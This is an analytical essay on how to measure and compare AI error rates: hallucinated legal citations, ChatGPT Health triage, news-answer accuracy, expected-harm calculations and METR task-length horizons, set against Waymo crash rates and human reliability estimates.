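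*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often chatbots make up cases when asked to draft legal documents, which neither of those tests did. The researchers gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests, modelled on real filings in which courts had found invented citations. Each model had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so these were the versions that people without a lawyer were most likely to have used.

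The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and in Westlaw. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with another name. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024 the best version of GPT-4o invented only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, the latest model in the test, invented 6.57%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

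It is unclear why the rate rose again. Newer models include more citations in each document than GPT-3.5 did and cite less famous cases, which makes their work harder to check. But the obscurity of the cases can't fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and still had the lowest rate.

These error rates are per citation, but a court receives whole documents. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have roughly a 49% chance of including at least one invented case, compared with 12% for the best GPT-4o. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make both figures lower.

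In another respect the rates are too low, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for claims they don't support, which can mislead a court just as badly. But their description of the experiment does not mention web search, and a chatbot that looked up each case might invent fewer. None of the eight models dates from 2026, so the test can't show whether the newest ones have improved.

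No one has measured how often lawyers invented cases before language models. Ordinary citation errors were more common than invented cases, which Liu and colleagues call rare. When they ran an AI checker over excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, it found more than ten human citation errors.

They had built that checker to see whether software could catch other software's errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from the old briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions. They tested several models on a sample of 390 items. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Opus 4.8, a Claude model running in the coding tool Claude Code, caught only 63% of the errors, but about 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

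Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The sample included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The best models caught most of the cases that didn't exist. They were much worse at catching wrong page numbers, and for many cases only the paid services have the correct ones.

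### Why the court database is a count and not a rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known database of court and tribunal decisions worldwide that deal with material an AI made up, mostly fake cases. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and adds a few in which AI use was only alleged. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he had found 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

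The number of court filings with known chatbot mistakes can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI. A filing doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote it unless the chatbot made a mistake that somebody noticed. Tesla's critics had the same problem with its robotaxis, although outsiders could at least estimate their mileage.

The numerator is incomplete as well. A fake citation enters the database only if the other side or the judge looks it up, the judge writes about it, and the decision reaches Charlotin. He states that he does not track all fake citations. Judges can miss them, and some have issued orders that contain them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how a US appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case in October 2026 after his court issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and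 statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the order.

The total has risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. More people may be using the models, judges may be looking harder, or Charlotin may be hearing about more of the decisions, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse.

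Late reporting appears to affect the yearly counts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. Charlotin's database had only 712 entries two days before the end of 2025. If the tracker is his, as the totals suggest, he added more than 200 older decisions after the year ended.

The same delay makes the latest trend hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reported research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. That could be the first sign that lawyers are checking their work or that the tools have improved. It could also be partly an illusion, because the most recent months are still missing the most decisions.

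Products are also harder to compare without knowing how often each is used. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that, on Charlotin's data, specialist legal tools seem more reliable than mainstream chatbots. But Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. If lawyers use ChatGPT much more often than the specialist products, it could appear more often in the database and still be no less reliable.

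People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries in the database, more than lawyers do, but nobody knows how many others who represented themselves used a chatbot without getting into trouble.

Research on scientific publishing shows a better way to measure these errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checks all the references in four large collections of papers and measures how many match no known publication. Some references failed to match before language models existed, because people misspell titles and databases have gaps, so the researchers attribute only the rise above that earlier share to AI. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports the resulting estimate of about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

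Unlike the court database, this method has a known denominator and a human benchmark, but it measures references in published papers rather than the answers a model gave. It would be hard to repeat for US courts because the federal records system charges by the page and the free databases are incomplete.

### Medical triage

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which offers health guidance to the public. People can ask it how soon they need to see a doctor, a decision known as triage. A wrong answer to that question can do more harm than most legal errors, and the patient may act on it before anyone else sees it.

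That February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine published the first independent safety evaluation of the service in *Nature Medicine*, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Clinicians wrote descriptions of 60 patients across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each description in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. They compared the chatbot's advice with the judgement of three physicians, who had independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

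AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies and too urgent for 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well with the two groups of cases in between. The epocrates summary *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives error rates of 48% and 35%, but those appear to be the shares that the chatbot got right.

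ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, or whose breathing was failing to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Ramaswamy said in the article that it struggled with emergencies where the danger was not immediately obvious.

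This bad result came mainly from the model rather than from patients leaving out important symptoms, because the researchers wrote the case descriptions themselves. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported that in one case the chatbot identified signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

Still, when the wording of the description played down the symptoms, the odds that the chatbot would recommend less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. Real patients often play down their symptoms, so in practice some failures would begin with the patient's description and the model would make them worse. But a real conversation might go better than the test, because the chatbot could ask a follow-up question. A test based on written descriptions can't show which effect is stronger.

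The 52% figure also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health fails the people who use it, because it applies only to emergencies, and nobody knows what share of health questions involve one. Digital Health, citing OpenAI, reports that around 40 million US adults use ChatGPT Health for health advice each day, so even a small share would be a lot of people. The figure also depends on fewer cases than the 960 responses suggest, because they concern only 60 patients, and only some of those had an emergency.

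The three physicians decided the right answers, but no other doctor or triage nurse took the same test, so the study has no human benchmark. Doctors disagree about urgency, so some would have got some cases wrong. For a person at home at night, the more relevant comparison may be with what they would have done without a chatbot, which the study didn't measure either.

### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports the largest test of AI answers about news, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU and BBC, the journalists marked more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. They checked whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion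 from fact and gave enough context.

An EBU–BBC study of AI assistants' answers about news found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. One in five had a major accuracy problem, such as invented details or outdated information. When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had some kind of issue, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

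The error rate for the same answers could be 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on what counts as an error. That choice matters as much here as it did when IIHS decided which of Waymo's crashes to count. The 20% figure comes closest to measuring how often answers were false. The 45% figure also includes answers that may have been true but cited the wrong source or left out context.

Gemini had a significant problem with sources in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini raised the combined rate to 31%.

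The judges worked for the organisations whose news the assistants were using, so they knew the subject well but had a stake in the result. In its press release, EBU (2025) used the findings to urge regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. Nobody marked the broadcasters' own reports by the same criteria, so there is no human benchmark. A strict reader would find missing context in many ordinary news stories too.

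The assistants have all changed since the summer of 2025. The EBU said it was looking into repeating the research regularly, but it does not appear to have published a new round in 2026.

### The rates side by side

| Setting | Exposure | What counted as an error | Rate | Date | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, three commercial products (Magesh and colleagues) | More than 200 questions | Incorrect information, or a source that doesn't support the point | 17–33% | 2024 | None |
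| Laws of 50 states, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI (Afane and colleagues) | 1,647 yes-or-no questions | Answer differs from government lawyers' tables | 42% and 36% | 2026 | Lawyers wrong on at least 8% |
| Legal research, four AI products (Vals AI) | 200 questions | Marks lost for accuracy | 19–22% | July 2025 | Lawyers lost 29% |
| Drafting legal documents, ChatGPT models (Liu and colleagues) | More than 8,000 citations across eight models | Case doesn't exist or has another name | 1.23% (best), 6.57% (latest) | Models from 2023–2025 | None; reportedly rare |
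| Court filings worldwide (Charlotin) | Unknown | Court found or implied reliance on AI-made material | No rate; 2,184 decisions | To October 2026 | None |
| Triage, ChatGPT Health (Mount Sinai) | 960 responses about 60 patients | Advice less urgent than physicians' judgement | 52% of emergencies | Published February 2026 | None |
| News questions, four assistants (EBU and BBC) | More than 3,000 answers | Significant issue, as judged by journalists | 45%; 20% for major accuracy problems | June–July 2025 | None |

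Law is the only one of the three fields where people have done the same work as the software, and how the two compare depends on the product. The four products in the Vals study scored higher than the lawyers, while Westlaw and Lexis+ AI made several times as many errors as the government's lawyers. In medicine and news, nobody has measured whether chatbots do worse than people.

These rates cannot be meaningfully averaged into a single figure for how often language models are wrong, because some are measured per citation and others per question, mark or emergency. A legal document with ten invented cases can count as ten errors, while a news answer with ten false statements counts as one. Waymo, by contrast, can add its miles in Phoenix to its miles in San Francisco because a mile is the same unit in both cities.

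Even with a common unit, averaging the error rates would require weights. Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its taxis drive, and a similar average for chatbots would weight each kind of question by how often people ask it. The researchers chose their questions for other reasons. Ramaswamy and colleagues included emergencies because missing one is dangerous, and Afane and colleagues chose unemployment law because government lawyers had already compiled the answers. Easier questions would have produced lower error rates for the same products.

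## Putting a rate per mile and a rate per answer on one scale

A chatbot that is wrong in 5% of its answers makes 50,000 errors per million answers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Dividing the first figure by the second makes the chatbot look about 75,000 times less reliable, but that ratio is meaningless because it compares answers with miles and errors of any kind with crashes that injure someone.

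The larger problem is that the two rates count errors at different stages. A test of answers counts every flaw, whether or not anyone would have acted on it. An injury-crash rate counts a driving error only if someone gets hurt. The 0.67 therefore leaves out cases where the car misjudges a cyclist's path but corrects itself a moment later, another driver brakes in time, or two vehicles touch without hurting anyone.

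In Doctronic's refill pilot, physicians disagreed with 9% of the chatbot's renewals, which is a measure of the chatbot alone. The state's early update reported no serious safety incidents, but doctors were checking the chatbot's work, so that result reflects the chatbot and the doctors together.

Some recent tests are especially strict about flaws. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested AI agents on 70 spreadsheet requests written by professionals, with 791 criteria, or about 11 per request. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in only 38.3% of attempts. Missing one criterion counted as a failure, the same as missing all of them, so the other 61.7% is not the share of workbooks that would have cost somebody money.

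### From deaths per mile to errors per decision

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, tried to put drivers and models on one scale by converting miles into decisions. She started from about one US road death per 100 million miles and assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. That gives one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, or a success rate of 99.99999999% (the figure printed in the post has an extra nine). For AI, she cited a success rate of about 99.997%, or one failure in about 33,000, which the AI safety group Redwood Research had reached with text-generating models. On these figures, drivers are roughly 300,000 times more reliable.

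She presented these as rough estimates and was confident that people would stay many orders of magnitude ahead however anyone did the calculation. The result is less certain than she thought, because the death rate comes from official statistics but the number of decisions per mile is a guess. Every tenfold change in that guess adds or removes a nine in the reliability figure.

| Assumed decisions per mile | Decisions per death | Decisions without a fatal error |
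|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 99.999999999% |
| 100 (Vance's assumption) | 10 billion | 99.99999999% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 99.9999999% |
| 1 | 100 million | 99.999999% |
| 1 every 100 miles | 1 million | 99.9999% |

Drivers are equally safe in every row. The last row reflects an objection by ArthurB, a commenter on Vance's post, that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because the next decision can correct most mistakes. If a decision that could kill someone comes up once every 100 miles, the drivers' advantage over Redwood's models falls from a factor of 300,000 to a factor of 30.

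The answer also depends on which harm is counted. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Still assuming 100 decisions per mile, that works out to one harmful error in about 27 million decisions, instead of one in 10 billion.

Vance made a similar estimate for staff at McDonald's, which serves about 70 million people a day. She assumed that one news story a year reports an employee racially abusing a customer, and that a tenth of such incidents reach the news, which gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. The number of customers is fairly solid, but the number of incidents is a guess. If only one incident in 10,000 reaches the news, the rate is one in 2.5 million. A comparison based on news reports favours the human staff, because a chatbot's insult usually leaves a written record and an insult at a counter may not.

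Other commenters explained why so few human errors end in disaster. avturchin recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. He gave no source, but if the figure is even roughly right, a pilot's error rate is a very poor guide to how often planes crash. RedMan credited road and vehicle engineers with some of the nines of reliability, since their designs make crashes easier to avoid and less damaging.

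Another commenter, dadadarren, thought that everyday jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make, so putting an AI in the same job would cause trouble even if it made no more mistakes than a person. Courts, for example, have long dealt with lawyers who stretch a precedent or get a page number wrong, but had little reason to check whether a cited case existed. Safeguards that catch most human errors may therefore catch far fewer of a model's, and a human success rate that depends on those safeguards doesn't carry over to a model in the same job.

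### Average cases and worst cases

Vance's estimate relies on a distinction between average-case and worst-case performance, which has held up better than her arithmetic. Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, which is what most benchmark scores measure. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the rare inputs where a mistake is most dangerous, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. She argued that researchers mostly built and tested models for the average case, while driving requires models to match people in the worst case.

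Her example was MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, on which the best models scored about 99.9%. Researchers could hardly measure higher accuracy because the test has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous. She told one commenter that 99.9% is practically perfect for some tasks but far from good enough for operating heavy machinery.

A death rate per mile is also an average, taken over easy and dangerous miles, but we can still learn something about the worst cases from it, because almost none of the deaths happen on easy miles. In an ordinary benchmark, failing a harmless question lowers the score as much as failing a dangerous one.

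A system can also improve its worst cases by declining to act. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, noted that drivers slow down when they see something they don't understand, and suggested that a digit reader could avoid nearly all its mistakes by answering "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of images. Ash Gray replied that getting a neural network to do this reliably was still a research problem. A language model that declines a task only reduces harm if somebody else takes over, just as stopping a car only helps if it stops somewhere safe.

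Vance's figures for AI are now out of date. She wrote in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, when she could fairly describe self-driving cars as stuck in "perpetual beta mode". Waymo's cars now have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and today's language models are far more capable than the ones Redwood tested. Vance expected AI to catch up eventually, with each extra nine of reliability typically taking another unit of engineering effort.

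Researchers have since designed tests that come closer to measuring worst-case performance. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) covers agents that build financial models in spreadsheets and scores their work on 56 points. It adds eight pass-or-fail checks because an average over those points can hide a disqualifying fault, such as a balance sheet that doesn't balance. AA-AnalystAgent, another spreadsheet test, shows how consistent a model is. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

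*GDP.pdf* (2026), a test on professional documents, is meant to show what a model gets right every time. In one item, about insurance for a recreational vehicle, the models read the main clause correctly but granted coverage without checking for an exclusion. The two best models passed 30.7% and 29.8% of the items. But at least two leading models had already failed each item when the researchers collected it, so those scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary document work. A road test held only at junctions where other drivers had crashed would have the same limitation.

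### Expected harm

None of these tests follows an error through to its consequences. A measure that works for both cars and language models has to do so, and four numbers are enough:

expected harm = tasks × error rate × chance an error goes uncaught × average harm per uncaught error

An error counts as caught if anyone or anything corrects it before it does harm, whether that is the system itself, a reviewer, a pharmacist or the driver of the other car. Harm can be measured in dollars, injuries or any other unit, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same one.

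Waymo's injury rate already combines the two middle terms. Researchers can calculate it by counting the resulting crashes, without knowing how often the cars misjudge something. For language models, researchers have mostly measured the error rate and know much less about the two terms after it.

In this example with invented numbers, a company has 10,000 billing requests to handle and two AI systems to choose from. System A gets 5% of requests wrong, but a clerk must approve each action and misses 4% of the errors. System B gets 1% wrong and acts without approval. Customers report 10% of its errors in time, and the other 90% go through. An error that goes through costs $200 on average.

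| | Errors | Uncaught errors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, with the clerk | 500 | 20 | $4,000 |
| System B, no approval | 100 | 90 | $18,000 |
| System A, no approval | 500 | 450 | $90,000 |

With the clerk in place, System A makes five times as many errors as System B and does less than a quarter of the harm. Without the clerk, System A does five times as much harm as System B. Its error rate is 5% throughout, so a buyer who knew only the error rates could not tell which system was safer to use. (The clerk's wages are left out, and could easily exceed the harm prevented.)

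Rare disasters can dominate the last term. Suppose that one uncaught error in 1,000 costs $1 million instead of $200. The average harm per uncaught error rises to about $1,200, and System B's expected harm rises from $18,000 to about $108,000. But with only 90 uncaught errors, the company would have roughly a 9% chance of seeing one or more of these losses, so it would most likely record only $18,000 in harm, far less than the expected amount.

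The formula is exact only if the last term is the average harm of uncaught errors, which may differ from the average for all errors. Reviewers can easily spot an absurd answer but may miss a plausible one that does more harm. The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, for instance, tended to be the less obvious ones, which a patient would probably miss too. If uncaught errors are more harmful on average, using the average for all errors makes the system look safer than it is.

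### The failures OpenAI's graders called catastrophic

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few attempts to sort a model's failures by severity. It tested models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied finished examples. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with the human expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one.

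The researchers then asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in the cases it had lost. The experts rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning the work would be "harmful or dangerously wrong" if used. Examples include insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and suggesting something that would cause physical harm. They rated about another 26% as bad and unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining ratings, nearly half, judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

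The 3% is a share of GPT-5's failures, not of all its work. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and 3% of 61% is about 1.8% of everything it produced. The true share could be higher, because nobody graded the winning work for severity, and a well-presented report can beat a human's and still contain a dangerous mistake. The sample was also small, with three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, so 1.8% is about a dozen pieces of work.

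There is also no human benchmark, because the paper gives no severity ratings for the experts' own work, some of which may have been dangerous too. A later version of *GDPval* adds that the test excludes dangerous or clearly harmful types of task, so the 1.8% figure may be too low for jobs where mistakes matter most.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what models could save, but acknowledged that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. An expert's work on a task cost $361 on average, while GPT-5's cost less than a dollar, so using GPT-5's work without reading it would save about $360 a task. If 1.8% of that work is catastrophic, the saving disappears once the average catastrophe costs roughly $20,000. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost a company that much, though insulting a customer rarely does. Counting the damage from work that was merely bad would lower this threshold,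 and it would be higher if the experts sometimes made catastrophic mistakes too.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a severity figure for any model newer than GPT-5, for which the later version of *GDPval* still gives about 3%. The company has since reported better results against human experts. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons, according to *Introducing GPT-5.2*, and a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* puts the best model at roughly 74%. IBTimes UK reported only that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up.

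Those gains don't show how much the number of catastrophic failures has fallen. If 3% of losses were still catastrophic, a model that lost 26% of its comparisons would produce catastrophic work about 0.8% of the time. But the 3% may have changed. In the later version of *GDPval*, graders noted broken formatting in 5.05% of GPT-5's samples and factual errors in 2.22%. A model could win many more comparisons if its developer fixed the formatting alone, and dangerous mistakes would then make up a larger share of its remaining losses.

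### Which comparisons hold

It is fair to compare a system with people who do the same work if the same measure applies to both. Waymo's comparison with drivers in the same counties meets that condition reasonably well, as does the Vals AI comparison of legal research products with lawyers. It is also reasonable to ask how far each system is ahead of or behind its own human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the legal products lost about a quarter to a third fewer marks for accuracy than the lawyers. But the first figure measures harm and the second measures flaws in answers, so the larger percentage doesn't show that the cars are safer to leave unsupervised than the legal products.

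The right human benchmark depends on whom the system replaces. In a reply to ArthurB under Vance's post, Douglas_Knight pointed out that a robotaxi first replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, but that cheaper taxis might also replace drunk drivers.

Driving and language model failures can both be counted per hour of human work, but sharing a denominator doesn't make the failures comparable. The GDPval tasks took experts about 6.7 hours on average, so GPT-5 produced something catastrophic about once in every 370 hours' worth of work. American drivers have a crash with injuries about once in 61,000 hours of driving. These rates make GPT-5 seem about 165 times worse, but the crashes actually hurt people, whereas GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic only if somebody had used the work, and some of them may have been insults.

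Comparing percentages of correct decisions is even worse, because a model's 95% comes from marking its answers, while a driver's 99.99999999% comes from a guess about how many decisions a driver makes per mile. Neither technology's record is evidence about the other's safety. Waymo's low crash rate, for example, doesn't show that a chatbot can safely renew prescriptions. A fair comparison would need the harm that language models cause despite all checks, divided by a known amount of work. None of the error rates for law, medicine and news measures that.

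## Why errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that repairs live software may take a hundred actions in a row, and one wrong action can ruin the result. The agent can therefore get nearly every action right and still fail most of its tasks.

### From one step to a hundred

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that one doesn't make another more or less likely, and that any error ruins the task for good. The agent then succeeds only if it gets every step right:

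chance of success over n steps = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

Both assumptions are too simple. An agent can make a mistake without failing the task, for example if it runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the bug. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, a 1% error rate per step has the effect of a 0.1% rate, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

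Errors also tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% it would complete if errors were spread evenly, because most of its errors fall on tasks that it would have failed anyway.

An early error can also spoil later steps. An agent that reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet may do every later calculation correctly, but on the wrong numbers. In a 100-step task with a 1% error rate per step, an average of one step would be wrong if errors never spread, and about 37 if each error spoiled every step after it. Mistakes found late also take more work to fix, because the agent has to redo everything it built on them.

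Errors accumulate less in driving. A car that brakes too hard in one mile usually starts the next mile no worse off, so an error rate per mile describes a long trip fairly well. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile trip has about a 99.9997% chance of avoiding one.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is where the curve crosses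 80%.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This suggests that agents repair some of their errors. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

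A model with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks reliably and fail others every time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

Few people would leave an agent unsupervised on work that it gets wrong half the time, and time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. On its older set of tasks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the figures were at least 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes.

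### Ord's half-life argument

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success would then decline like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon, H, as its half-life:

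chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because the chance of completing three stretches at 80% each is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32.

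The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The table includes the 25-minute figure from METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon if it declines (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
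| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 h 9 min | At least 2 h 25 min |

The last column reflects a change of mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a Weibull curve, which adds a number, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task:

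chance of success = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which makes the predicted 80% horizon about 15% of the 50% horizon. This prediction is closer to the measured ratio than the constant-rate prediction for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5's measured ratio is still well below the prediction, which puzzled Ord, who thought noise in the data might be the reason.

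For people, k is about 0.37, so their success rate falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks. If their failure rate per hour were constant, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

This pattern could mean that people, and to a lesser extent agents, recover from their mistakes as they work, but clustering can also produce it. If an agent can't do certain tasks at all, it will fail many of them early, and the longer tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it. Ord had made a similar point about the human results, which combine people of different ability. GPT-5's tasks divide into those it always passes and those it always fails, which suggests that clustering explains at least part of the decline.

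If two agents have the same 50% horizon, one whose failure rate declines during a task will do better on tasks longer than that horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than one whose failure rate is constant. An agent with a five-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only about 16 seconds if it followed a Weibull curve with a shape parameter, k, of 0.6. METR uses a third kind of curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

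### Where the measurements run out

METR's set has too few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the Mythos Preview figure shows only that the model had reached the limit of the test. The uncertainty was already large below that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there are few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often estimates.

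In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

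This also affects the comparison of success levels. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at 25 and 27 minutes, both fall in the range of task lengths where difficulty barely changes. A small difference in success rate there could move a model's 80% horizon by many minutes, which may partly explain why Opus 4.5 looks so odd.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than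 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's ordinary tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. OpenAI's figures on its own research staff give some idea of the difference. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents independently completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

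By these figures, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is at most a few hours. The figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so at a constant rate, the success rate on the second group should be 46% squared, or 21%. It was 35%. But staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and may hand over long ones only when they expect success. The kind of work also made a large difference. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of models, but in only 25% when writing code to run models for users.

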